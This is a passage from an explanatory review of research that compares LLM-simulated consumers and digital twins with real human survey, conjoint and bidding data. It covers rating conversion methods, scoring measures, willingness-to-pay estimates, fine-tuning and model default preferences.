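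The subtraction is necessary because short sentences about buying things all have similar embeddings. Without it, every rating in the example would get a probability between 19% and 21%, and nearly any answer would have an average rating of about 3. But the subtraction also always gives the rating with the lowest similarity a probability of zero. The full formula has an extra term that can correct this, which the researchers left at zero. They wrote six sets of anchors to cover different ways a consumer might express the same intention, and averaged the results. The distribution for a survey is the average of the distributions for all its simulated consumers.

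This procedure creates some of the variety in the results. If a hundred simulated consumers all wrote the sentence above, the survey would still show 15 ratings of 2, 40 of 3, 35 of 4 and 10 of 5. A realistic spread of ratings is therefore weak evidence that simulated consumers differ as people do.

The wording of the anchors also matters. In a pilot with 17 test answers, each with an expected rating, Vera Pichardo found that anchors in everyday language beat formal ones by 29 percentage points. On a larger set of 69 answers in eight subject areas, semantic similarity rating gave exactly the expected number 65–67% of the time. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o read the answers and picked a number directly, they did so 87% and 83% of the time. Closeness in meaning doesn't always follow the order of the scale. For the "maybe" answer that supplied the range above, the nearest anchor was correctly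 the one for 3, but the next nearest was the one for 1.

Maier and colleagues adjusted their anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys they used to test the method, and say it is unclear how well the anchors would work elsewhere. "Somewhat possible" is a mild phrase for a 4 on a scale that ends at "definitely yes", and it probably moves a model's lukewarm answers up towards the human average.

### What the two scores measure

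The study scores the simulated panels on the shape of the answers and on the order of the products.

Distributional similarity measures how closely the spread of simulated ratings matches the spread of human ratings. For each rating, it compares the share of people who gave that rating or a lower one with the same share of the simulated panel. The score is one minus the largest gap. For example, 2% of people might rate a concept 1, 5% rate it 2, 18% rate it 3, 40% rate it 4 and 35% rate it 5. A simulated panel that always answers 3 would score 0.25, because 100% of its answers are 3 or lower, compared with 25% of people's. GPT-4o's actual score when asked for a number was 0.26.

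Correlation attainment concerns the order. The researchers averaged the ratings of each concept and calculated the correlation between the 57 human averages and the 57 simulated ones. Human averages are themselves noisy, so they also estimated how well people agree with people, by splitting each panel at random into two halves and correlating one set of halves with the other. They repeated this 2,000 times. Then

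correlation attainment = (average simulated–human correlation) / (average human–human correlation).

GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating reached a correlation of 0.72 with people, which was 90% of the human ceiling, so the ceiling was about 0.80. If the averages follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means the simulated panel and a human panel would agree on which of two randomly chosen concepts is better about 76 times in 100. Two human half-panels would agree about 80 times, and a coin toss would match a panel's choice 50 times.

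A simulated panel can exceed the ceiling because both human halves contain chance error. A panel that gave every concept's exact long-run average would correlate with either half at about √0.80, or 0.89, and would score 112%.

Both scores are based on how likely participants said they were to buy hypothetical products, not on actual purchases. Even so, the marketing news site PPC Land reported that language models could replicate "purchase decisions with 90% accuracy". The 90% is one correlation divided by another, not the share of people, products or purchases that the models got right. It would stay the same if every simulated rating were a full point too low.

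### Asking for a number, a sentence or a trained prediction

The scores below are for simulated consumers with full demographics who saw the concept slide as an image. The human average was 4.0.

| Model | Method | Correlation attainment | Distributional similarity | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct number | 82% | 0.26 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | Follow-up rating | 85% | 0.72 | 3.7 |
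| GPT-4o | Semantic similarity | 90% | 0.88 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Direct number | 80% | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Follow-up rating | 92% | 0.59 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Semantic similarity | 91% | 0.80 | 3.5 |

Semantic similarity rating clearly improves the shape of the answers, but its advantage in ordering the products is much less certain. Gemini did slightly better with the follow-up rating. When the researchers replaced the slide with its text alone, GPT-4o reached 90% by giving a number directly and only 83% with semantic similarity rating. With just 57 concepts, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.57 to 0.83, and the direct number's correlation of 0.66 is well inside it. A firm that only wants to rank ideas may gain little from the more elaborate method.

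The researchers also compared the language models with LightGBM, a standard machine-learning program that learns from tables of data. They trained it on about half of the surveys and tested it on the rest, repeating this 300 times with different splits. Its inputs were each product's category, price tier and concept source, plus five demographic facts about each respondent. LightGBM reached 65% of the human ceiling, compared with 83% for GPT-4o's follow-up ratings and 88% for semantic similarity rating on the same test halves. It scored 0.80 on the shape of the distribution, compared with 0.72 for follow-up ratings and 0.88 for semantic similarity rating.

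This is good evidence that the language model gets something useful out of the product description. LightGBM never saw the description, so the comparison is a low bar, though three crude facts about a product went notably far. Maier and colleagues stress that their method needs no training data. That is true of the model, but the researchers had the human answers while they adjusted the anchors and chose two models. Wiecki says in hugobowne's post that they tried eight or ten versions of the prompts, which is few by industry standards. A test on new surveys, with everything fixed beforehand, would show how much the tuning contributed.

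### Better distributions and a worse ranking

Without demographic personas, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave mostly 4s and 5s. Its average rating across surveys was 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the figures reported for people. Distributional similarity rose to 0.91 when the personas were removed, but correlation attainment fell from 92% to 50%.

The 50% is for the best of the six anchor sets. Attainment averaged 15.5% over all six, so the simulated panel's scores barely distinguished the products. The follow-up rating still recovered 64%, so the answers contained some information about the products, and most of it was lost in the conversion to similarities.

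The human averages vary little, which explains both scores. People liked nearly every product, and almost every survey had the same lopsided distribution of answers. A simulated panel that gave every product that distribution would match the surveys closely but be useless for choosing among the products. Some companies advertise realistic distributions, but a panel can produce them without using any information about the product concept.

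The main text of the study gives the standard deviation of the 57 human averages as 0.1, but an appendix gives it as 0.2, and the larger figure fits the other results better. The average panel had 163 members, so each half had about 80. If individual ratings vary by about one point, chance alone moves the average of 80 people by about 0.1. If the real differences between products were no larger than that, the averages from the two halves could not have correlated at 0.80.

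Simulated averages varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for Gemini. Maier and colleagues see this as a possible advantage because paid respondents tend to be too positive, and a simulated consumer who calls a product "kinda bougie" might be a better guide than a person who says it's good. They may be right, but nobody has checked whether the products the models rated low would have sold badly, so the extra spread could equally be exaggeration.

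Personas improved the ranking, but the simulated panel still didn't reliably show how customer groups differ. In both the human and the GPT-4o answers, purchase intent was highest in middle age. Gemini reproduced the lower ratings of younger people but not those of older people. Both models gave lower ratings for personas with money problems, as people did, but GPT-4o responded too strongly to one income description that contained the phrase "in danger". The models didn't consistently reproduce differences by gender, region and ethnicity. Maier and colleagues warn against relying on results for subgroups.

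### Whether the reasons are any good

The method produces a written answer from every simulated consumer. Maier and colleagues found these answers much more informative than those people wrote, which were often as short as "It's good". Firms could search the simulated answers for objections and selling points.

Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, checked such reasons against human ones. They showed 94 Indian women three sunscreen concepts: an Ayurvedic one at 499 rupees, a dermatologist's at 699 and a Korean one at 1,299. Each woman rated all three and explained why. The researchers sorted the explanations into seven types of reason, such as price or trust in the evidence, and marked each as counting for or against buying. Adding these reasons to what they already knew about the woman and the product cut the average error in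 predicting her rating from 0.86 points to 0.63.

The simulated consumers, which ran on Google's Gemma 4 with semantic similarity rating, often repeated the selling points on the concept board. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, whereas a simulated answer may list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy because the board presents them that way. Pandey and Jajoo also had a GPT-5-class model predict the reasons directly for 30 difficult cases. It never got the full set right, and ratings predicted from its reasons were less accurate than ratings predicted by assuming that the woman had no reasons. This is a small study of one product by two researchers at one company, Kairosity. Still, it suggests that simulated consumers may miss real objections, which matters to anyone using them to rewrite a product description.

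### Soft drinks in Nuremberg

The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions tested simulated consumers on brands instead of new concepts. In its *AI-generated respondents*, GPT-4 answered three surveys in place of 500 American consumers, using personas that matched them on ten demographic traits. Its answers were close to people's on general questions, such as what matters when choosing a soft drink, and it matched their awareness of famous brands. But its distribution of answers differed from the human one on 75% of the soft drink questions and 80% of the sportswear questions, while two human samples agreed closely with each other. These percentages count statistically significant differences, which are probably real but not necessarily large.

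In a follow-up, *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* (2026), Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues surveyed 461 Americans who regularly bought soft drinks about four famous brands, including Coca-Cola and Sprite, and four less familiar ones, including Moxie and Orangina. Participants said which brands they knew, would consider buying and had bought, and rated the brands they selected on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o then answered for each participant. The institute calls its simulated consumers digital twins, although the prompts contained only demographic facts such as age, occupation and financial situation.

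The simulated choices matched the real ones about 79% of the time. Both groups preferred the famous brands, but the simulated consumers picked them considerably more often than people did. The simulated consumers also rated all brands too high, especially the famous ones, and their ratings differed from the human ratings by 1.2 points on average. The simulated ratings varied less from person to person. The 79% is hard to judge without knowing how accurate a simple guess would have been, because if most people know and buy Coca-Cola, a program that predicts "yes" for everyone will be right most of the time.

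Kaiser and colleagues also tried semantic similarity rating. It produced more varied ratings than asking for a number did, but they were still more positive and less varied than real people's. The researchers call it "an improvement, but not a replacement for real data".

### Coffee

The largest errors appear in a study by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has the opposite commercial interest from PyMC Labs. For *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, Morris and Leff (2025) asked 1,519 American adults about coffee, then gave GPT-5 each person's demographics and political leanings and had it answer as that person from a list of options. The simulated percentages were off by 19.8 points on average, and chance could account for only two or three of those points in a sample that large.

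GPT-5 exaggerated how much coffee people drink and how many of them buy from well-known chains:

| Question | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drink coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% |
| Never drink coffee | 17% | 0% |
| Have heard of Starbucks | 91% | 100% |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% |

Part of this can happen even if a model is right about every individual. If each persona has a 60% chance of drinking coffee daily and the model always gives the most likely answer, the whole panel drinks coffee daily. That would explain the missing 17% who never drink it. It can't explain the Dunkin' result, because fewer than half of real people had bought there, so the most likely answer was no. There, as in Nuremberg, the simulated answers seem to reflect how famous a brand is more than how many people use it.

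Morris and Leff also ran a small concept test with six invented autumn drinks. Four of the drinks each drew between 18% and 21% of people's first choices. GPT-5 gave 66% of its first choices to one drink, a spiced pumpkin latte with toasted marshmallow.

Adding each person's coffee habits to the prompt reduced the average error from 20 points to 9 on a question about Starbucks's prices, and from 18 to 11 on the new drinks. The simulated consumers still never said Starbucks's prices were about the same as other chains'.

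With the same richer prompts, Morris and Leff estimated the Net Promoter Score of four coffee brands. The score is the share of customers who rate their willingness to recommend a brand at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the share who rate it 0 to 6. The simulated scores were all too low, by 18 points on average, whereas the Nuremberg ratings were too high. Both errors could occur if simulated consumers avoid extreme ratings. If 60% of people give a brand 10 and 40% give it 4, the average is 7.6 and the Net Promoter Score is +20. A simulated panel that always answers 8 has a higher average but a Net Promoter Score of zero.

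Errors remained large with a newer model. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, had GPT-5.2 answer 52 questions for 2,000 respondents, mostly on non-political subjects such as health care, education and technology. The average error was 14.5 points. They then used GPT-5.4, census records and some 15,000 earlier interviews to build the best system they could for 16 political questions. It came within about 2 points of the human results on approval of President Trump and voting intentions for Congress, but missed by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

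The average error in that system was 6.6 points for the whole population but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The simulated members of both parties were too moderate, and these errors partly cancelled out in the national figures.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the Colgate-Palmolive and Verasight results comes from the scoring. Maier and colleagues mainly test whether a panel ranks the products in the right order, which it can do even if every percentage is wrong. GPT-4o reached 82% of the human ceiling while answering 3 almost every time, with an occasional 2 or 4. The same panel would have failed badly on Verasight's measure, which compares the share of people who give each answer. Verasight also made GPT-5 choose from fixed options, the format in which Maier and colleagues found the answers least realistic.

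The questions also differed. A concept slide contains much of what a person needs to react to the product, such as what it does and roughly what it costs. A persona made of age, sex, income and state doesn't indicate whether the person went to Dunkin' last year. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a finding that demographic attributes explain only about 1.5% of the variation in how similarly two people answer. Morris and Leff likewise explain that their simulations did better on politics than on coffee because party and ideology predict a person's opinion of the president very well, while nothing comparable predicts opinions about lattes. The gains from adding coffee habits support this explanation.

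How closely a model matches people also depends on how positive the human answers are. Language models tend to be positive when they answer in words, and so were Colgate-Palmolive's respondents, who gave an average of 4 out of 5. The two biases happened to match, most closely when the model had no persona. In Nuremberg, people were less enthusiastic about soft drinks than GPT-4o was, so the same bias made the model's answers less accurate.

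The two tests of semantic similarity rating used slightly different methods. Maier and colleagues wrote their anchors by hand, adjusted them to the surveys and kept a full distribution for every answer. Kaiser and colleagues had the model write the reference statements and kept only the closest rating, which removes the variety that the conversion otherwise adds. Their weaker result may therefore be due as much to these differences as to the underlying idea.

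In all three studies, though, the simulated consumers exaggerated the differences between products. Their average ratings for the personal-care concepts were more spread out than people's, their lead for famous soft drinks over obscure ones was too large, and two thirds of them wanted the same latte. When they had to choose a number or an option, they also differed too little from one another. A firm that uses them to drop the weakest ideas from a long list can tolerate both errors, but one that takes a large simulated lead to mean a large market could order far too much stock.

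## Comparisons with what people say or commit to pay

Conjoint studies and auctions with binding bids measure people's valuations in dollars, so they test a simulation more strictly than ratings do.

### From choices to dollars

Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, used conjoint questions to estimate what OpenAI's models would pay for features of ordinary products. Brand and Ngwe work for Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI. In a March 2023 pilot, the researchers told text-davinci-003 that it was a shopper with a typical American income who could buy a tube of Colgate, a tube of Crest or nothing. Each tube cost $0.99, $1.99 or $2.99 and came with or without fluoride, which makes 36 pairs. The researchers collected 300 answers for each pair.

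They analysed the 10,800 answers with a logit model, the standard statistical model for choices of this kind. It gives each tube a score:

score = brand value − 0.484 × price + 1.647 if the tube has fluoride.

The brand value was −0.801 for Colgate and −0.491 for Crest, and buying nothing scores zero. A $1.99 Colgate with fluoride scores −0.12, and a $0.99 Crest without fluoride scores −0.97. The logit model calculates the share of shoppers who choose an option by raising e to the power of its score and dividing by the total for all three options. This gives 39% for Colgate, 17% for Crest and 44% for buying nothing.

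Fluoride adds 1.647 to the score, and each extra dollar takes 0.484 away. A tube with fluoride could therefore cost $3.40 more than the same tube without it and still be equally attractive:

willingness to pay = feature coefficient / price coefficient = 1.647 / 0.484 = $3.40.

The human figure, $3.27, comes from a conjoint study of 401 people that Fong, Guo and Rao ran in September 2020. They had confirmed that its estimates were consistent with real market outcomes, and their results came too late to be in the training data of text-davinci-003. The model's willingness to pay to avoid aluminium in deodorant had the right sign, but at $0.91 it was less than half the $1.97 for people.

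The division also removes information about how predictably the simulated shoppers choose. If every score in the toothpaste example were twice as large, their choices would be more predictable, and the shares would be 41% for Colgate, 7% for Crest and 52% for buying nothing. Crest would lose more than half its sales, but fluoride would still be worth $3.40, because both coefficients would double. A simulation can therefore match people's average willingness to pay for a feature and still be wrong about how many people buy.

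Brand and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. When they asked the model directly how much more it would pay for fluoride, the average answer was $1.20. They then estimated demand curves for Colgate with and without fluoride, and the gap between them was $1.19 when the tube without fluoride cost $3.00. They judged both methods inferior to conjoint questions and dropped them. Both estimates were little more than a third of what people would pay, but a firm with no human figure for comparison would have had three estimates, two of which agreed.

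They had another reason to prefer features to whole products. When asked for the most it would pay for a particular Microsoft laptop, the model gave a median answer of $1,000, about the laptop's market price. A model may answer such questions by repeating price tags. Shops rarely list a price for fluoride by itself, so the model has less to copy.

The pilot's results were consistent with earlier checks. In slides on a previous version of the work, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2024) reported that the model's demand fell as the price rose, varied with the shopper's income and depended on past purchases. Economists expect these patterns in real consumers, but a model could reproduce them and still be far off in dollar amounts.

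### Toothpaste, laptops and tablets

In April 2024 Brand and colleagues ran five conjoint surveys, each with about 300 Americans recruited through Prolific. Two were about toothpaste, two about laptops and one about tablets. Each person made 12 choices between two products and could then decline to buy. The researchers put the same kinds of choice to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the January 2024 version, and covered every possible combination of features, because survey fatigue isn't a concern with a model. For laptops that meant 5,778 pairs.

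GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked the toothpaste features in nearly the same order as people did. Its answers valued strawberry and cinnamon below mint by roughly the same amounts as people's answers did. But its willingness to pay for fluoride was $8.20, compared with $2.60 for people. In the second toothpaste survey, which added new flavours, the figures were $9.30 and $2.90.

No tube in these surveys cost more than $2.99, and prices differed by at most $2. If a shopper values fluoride at $8.20, a $2 saving offsets only a quarter of that value, so price almost never decides the choice. The $8.20 is extrapolated far beyond the prices shown to the model. It is better read as a sign that the shopper would hardly ever give up fluoride to save money than as an amount to add to a price.

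The amount also depended on the rest of the survey. In the pilot design, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers put the value of fluoride at $4.42, or $4.95 when the prompt left out the shopper's income. Brand and colleagues think the figure roughly doubled because the new prompts included flavours and pairs of tubes from the same brand. People's valuations varied little, from $2.60 to $3.27 across three surveys with different designs.

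GPT-3.5 Turbo valued laptop storage and memory at 64% to 90% of what people did, the best result in the main studies. Its other errors would have been expensive for a manufacturer. People would pay more for a MacBook than for a Microsoft Surface with the same specifications, but the model valued the MacBook less. It also preferred a 13-inch screen to a 15-inch one, and to every other size the researchers tested, smaller or larger. On tablets, it valued storage, memory and screen size 70% to 312% more than people did.

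Firms most want to test new features, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly on them. Its responses implied a value of about $1,074 for a built-in projector, roughly three times the human figure, on laptops that cost $1,000 to $1,400. They also implied a willingness to pay extra for pancake-flavoured toothpaste, whereas people would have needed a discount of about $7.00 to accept it. Cucumber flavour had the same problem. The responses seemed to favour novelty for its own sake, since the model more often declined to buy when the new flavours weren't on offer.

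The wording of the question changed how many simulated shoppers bought anything. When the prompt ended "Which laptop, if any, did you purchase?", only a handful bought nothing. Many more bought nothing when asked "Did you purchase a laptop? If so, which one?" Brands' shares among buyers were similar in both cases, so a firm could get the same brand ranking from either wording but very different sales forecasts. The model also favoured whichever product came first, so Brand and colleagues showed each product first in half the runs.

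### Six models and several kinds of customer

Brand and colleagues repeated the first laptop survey with Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o came closest to matching people's answers. The smaller Llama undervalued nearly everything, and the Claude models' answers implied a far higher willingness to pay for a MacBook than those of people or the other models. GPT-4o valued the projector at about $333, which is very close to the human figure and less than a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Its answers also favored 15-inch screens. All six models are now old. The differences between them matter more than any single score, because a firm that switches to a newer model can't assume that its simulated customers will keep the same tastes.

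The simulation failed more clearly when Brand and colleagues asked about particular groups of customers. They added income, gender or race to the prompt and compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with those of the matching people in the survey:

| | People, income under $50,000 | People, income over $150,000 | Model, income under $50,000 | Model, income over $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an extra gigabyte of memory | $17.80 | $19.40 | −$4.40 | $99.60 |
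| Share who bought nothing | 49% | 47% | 95% | 34% |

Richer and poorer people in the survey behaved almost alike. The model apparently based its answers mainly on each shopper's income, much as simulated shoppers focused on a rival's price in the Coca-Cola test. It did order the income groups correctly in one case, the MacBook, where willingness to pay rose with income among both people (from $12.50 to $225.60) and simulated shoppers (from −$2.60 to $722.52).

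The $99.60 figure is hard to interpret because the price coefficient for the highest income group was positive, meaning that these simulated shoppers liked a laptop more when it cost more. The formula for willingness to pay calculates the price rise that would cancel the appeal of a better feature, and no price rise can do that if a higher price adds to the appeal.

### What fine-tuning repaired

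Brand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 3,600 answers from one survey, formatted as pairs of prompts and replies, and then gave it the questions from a different survey. The second survey had new respondents and included product features that were missing from the training data.

| Feature | People | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | $2.90 | $9.30 | Close to people |
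| Pancake flavour | About −$7.00 | Positive | −$2.40 |
| Cucumber flavour | Negative | Positive | Negative, within 30% of people |
| MacBook instead of Surface | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Built-in projector | About a third of $1,074 | $1,074 | Close to people |
| Larger laptop screen | Positive | Negative | No better |

The improvement on pancake, cucumber and the projector is the strongest evidence in the study for simulated consumers, because the model had to extrapolate. The data it learned from showed people rejecting strawberry and cinnamon, which may have taught it that they want toothpaste to taste of mint. The projector is harder to explain. If the model had only learned to give price more weight, all the dollar values would have fallen, since they share a denominator. But the value of storage, which had been too low, rose towards the human figure, so the model must have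 learned something about the relative value of features.

The evidence covers only three new features, all from surveys that the same researchers ran on the same panel in the same month. GPT-4o also got the projector about right without fine-tuning. The results show that extrapolation within a category is possible, but not how often it works. A firm could have used the fine-tuned model to reject pancake toothpaste, but it would have badly misjudged how much people disliked it.

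Brand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on laptops and asked it about tablets, which had the same kinds of features. Fine-tuning moved its values for brand, storage and memory further from people's and switched its preference about screen size to the wrong sign. They suggest that the laptop and tablet ranges didn't overlap enough. The laptops started at 8 gigabytes of memory and 256 of storage, the most that any tablet had, so the model had no examples from most of the tablet range.

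Fine-tuning also did not recover the differences between customer groups. The researchers trained the model again with each respondent's income and gender in the prompt. Its average values came closer to the human averages, but it gave nearly the same answer for everyone. In the second laptop survey, men would pay $50 less for a MacBook than for a Surface, and women would pay $249 more. The fine-tuned model estimated $45 more for men and $57 more for women. Brand and colleagues conclude that a firm interested in specific customer groups may need to train a separate model for each, which would require many past surveys of each group.

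*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), a Stanford working paper, reports similar gains for a related measure, the payment people would accept to give up a digital or traditional good. Fine-tuning and detailed information about each person improved the predictions, while changing the temperature or prompting strategy made little difference. Accuracy still varied by good and demographic group.

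### Bids that can oblige people to buy

Respondents in the conjoint surveys did not have to buy the toothpaste. A 2026 study by Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger in the *Journal of Marketing Analytics* used a stricter benchmark. Its human participants stated the highest price they would pay for a product under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rules, which could oblige them to buy it. The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT models for this price, using simulated consumers who matched the participants' characteristics.

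*AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of four products. In that study, the simulated consumers' average willingness to pay was about 86% higher than people's for a chocolate product, about 3% higher for a glass bottle, and lower for earplugs. The models also overstated the value of another product that, like the chocolate, people buy mainly for pleasure.

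Hypothetical bias could explain the error for the chocolate, but not easily the one for the earplugs. A model that learned how people answer surveys would overstate what they pay, as survey respondents usually do, yet the simulated figure for the earplugs was too low. Because the errors run in both directions, a firm can't fix the answers with a single discount. Scaling all the simulated figures down until the chocolate was right would leave the bottle about 45% too low. Finding the right correction for a new product takes at least a small sample of human answers about that product.

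The estimates were too high for the pleasurable products and mixed for the practical ones, but two products of each kind are too few to establish a general pattern. Oetzel and Maiberger also used different versions of GPT for different products, so the difference in results between chocolate and earplugs could come partly from the models.

Some of their original prompts gave the model a range of prices that the human participants had not seen. Removing the range changed the estimates substantially, bringing them closer to people's for some products but not for others. Gui and Toubia had found the same sensitivity when they asked GPT-4o mini to forecast the results of a grocery survey. A range gives a model a cue about what a normal price is. Without it, the model relies on whatever prices it associates with the product, which may be no better.

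### A good average and a bad price

The glass bottle is the most instructive of the four. The average simulated answer was off by only 3%, but the answers were spread differently from people's and led to a different result when the researchers modelled the best price.

An invented example shows how this happens. A product costs 4 to make. Ten people would pay at most 6, 6, 8, 8, 10, 10, 10, 12, 14 and 16, an average of 10. Of ten simulated consumers, three would pay at most 5, 5 and 9, and the other seven would pay at most 12. Their average is 10.3, which is also 3% too high.

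| Price | Real buyers | Real profit | Simulated buyers | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 6 | 36 | 7 | 42 |
| 12 | 3 | 24 | 7 | 56 |
| 14 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Based on the simulation, the seller charges 12 and expects seven buyers and a profit of 56. Only three real people will pay 12, so the seller earns 24, a third less than the 36 it would have earned at 10. If it has already made seven units and can't sell the other four, it earns 8.

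The simulated consumers in this example are too alike, and seven of them give the same number. Real models also do this, as the snow-shovel experiment showed. Brand and colleagues found that a model asked for "an amount in dollars" gave only round figures. If a model repeats a familiar shelf price, most of its simulated consumers will seem willing to pay exactly that price, and it will appear to be the best price to charge.

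An error in the average can also be harmless. Suppose a simulation matched the ten people perfectly, except that its keenest buyer would pay 30 instead of 16. The average would be 11.4, which is 14% too high, but the best price would still be 10. The simulation has to be right about how many people would buy at the prices the firm is considering, but it can be wrong elsewhere without reducing profit. Two simulations with the same average error can therefore have very different effects on profit, and a simulation with a more accurate average can be worse for setting prices.

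### Whose tastes the answers reflect

GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for 13-inch screens and the Claude models' preference for MacBooks suggest that some of the answers reflect the models' defaults. A persona leaves most of a shopper's tastes unstated, so the model has to fill them in. If it uses its defaults, a firm that surveys a thousand simulated customers is mostly measuring the defaults of one model.

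*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured these defaults directly by having 28 language models choose between hotels as booking agents, not as stand-ins for human respondents. Kireyev built the choices from the listings of 179 real hotels in New York City, with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night, and varied details such as the price and the review score between tasks. In one task, a three-star hotel with a review score of 8.0 cost $148 and a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2 cost $281. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini and the smallest DeepSeek model in the comparison chose the more expensive one.

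Kireyev fitted a logit model to each language model's choices, as Brand and colleagues did, but used the logarithm of the price. With a logarithm, an extra dollar matters less when the price is already high. If β is the price coefficient, an extra dollar on a $250 room lowers the score by β / 250. The value of one more point on the ten-point review scale is then

(review coefficient / β) × $250.

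GPT-5.4 valued an extra point at $107, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini at $222, and the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, at $500. Across the 20 models with reliable estimates, the values ranged from $68 to $1,071. Given identical choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. The stronger models chose more consistently, but neither a model's strength nor the company that made it predicted whether it gave more weight to price or quality.

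Some of these preferences resemble those in the grocery tests. Several models, most clearly GPT-5.4 Nano, preferred slightly expensive rooms to the cheapest ones, as though a low price signalled a bad hotel. Of the 23 models whose choices depended on the options, eleven preferred all five big hotel chains to similar independent hotels. That number fell to seven after Kireyev accounted for the neighbourhood, so location explained part of the preference.

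The other five models, all small with open weights, chose whichever hotel came first 88% to 100% of the time. This bias can go unnoticed in studies of simulated consumers because researchers routinely shuffle the order of the options. If a model always picks the first of two products and each comes first half the time, the results will show an evenly split market. A researcher could mistake that for a population with varied tastes, when the model hasn't used the descriptions. Comparing the answers under the two orders would reveal the bias.

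People's valuations of hotel quality vary widely, but the 23 models' valuations were above the range that earlier research on human bookers had documented. The size of the gap is uncertain because the dollar values changed when Kireyev changed the format of the question, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. His test doesn't show how much of a model's default valuation remains when it plays a described person. If much of it remains, a firm that moved its simulated panel from GPT-5.4 to the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano might see its estimate of customers' willingness to pay for quality rise almost fivefold, even if the customers hadn't changed.

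In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models make choices as a travel assistant, estimated their willingness to pay with a logit model and compared it with human values. The larger models gave meaningful figures, but these differed systematically from people's for particular attributes, and overall the models would pay more than people would. The excess grew when the options included expensive ones or when the prompt described a business traveller. Business travellers do often pay more, so a higher figure for that persona isn't necessarily an error. The effect of expensive options is more worrying for a pricing study, because adding a luxury room to the list gives no information about what a particular traveller can afford.

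## Digital twins tested against the people they copy

A digital twin leaves the model less of a shopper's taste to fill in than a persona does, and it also allows a stricter test. Researchers can check each twin's answer against the one its human counterpart gave, whereas with a panel of personas they can only compare totals, such as the share of simulated and real shoppers who would buy. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among the respondents would leave the overall results unchanged. Only a person-by-person comparison would show that the answers had been assigned to the wrong people.

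### Two thousand people and five hundred questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, for this kind of test. In early 2025 they recruited Americans through Prolific for four waves of surveys. The 2,058 people who finished all four spent an average of 2.4 hours and earned $37. The first three waves contained 500 questions: 14 on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on knowledge and reasoning, 34 on economic preferences such as patience, 48 from well-known experiments on biases, and 40 that repeated Gui and Toubia's survey of groceries at random prices.

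Two weeks later, the fourth wave repeated the experiments and the grocery survey. People's new answers matched their old ones with 81.7% accuracy, which sets the test–retest ceiling. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 mini each person's other answers and had it predict their answers to the repeated questions. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, or 88% of the ceiling.

Random answers scored 59.2%, which is already 72% of the ceiling, so the twins' 88% is less impressive than it sounds. The twins closed a little over half the gap between random answers and the ceiling.

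The twins also reproduced about half of the treatment effects found in the human participants: six of ten in experiments that compared separate groups, and two of five in experiments that compared each person's answers across conditions. Many of the failures occurred because the twins answered more accurately or logically than people did. One experiment tests whether mentioning a high or low number first shifts people's guesses about how many African countries are in the United Nations. Almost 99% of the twins gave the correct number, 54, so the first number had no effect. In another, 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of the twins refused it.

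The grocery results were more encouraging. The twins' average demand fell as prices rose, apart from an odd response to free products. Their demand curve was generally closer to the human curve than the one from GPT-4o mini without personal data. The human curves from the third and fourth waves were almost identical. Individuals change their answers from one fortnight to the next, but the changes largely cancel out in the average, so a firm that only needs the curve should hold a simulation to a higher standard than the 81.7%.

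Toubia and colleagues tried more than a dozen ways of building the twins, including fine-tuning, and accuracy stayed between about 68% and 72%. In the journal version, *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), they suggest treating these results as a lower bound because other researchers may find better methods.

### Nineteen new studies

Famous experiments are a weak test because a model's training data may describe them. Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same participants back between April and June 2025 for 19 new preregistered studies, on subjects such as luxury goods, online privacy, sharing news and hiring algorithms. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes. The twins ran on GPT-4.1 and took the same surveys.

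| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

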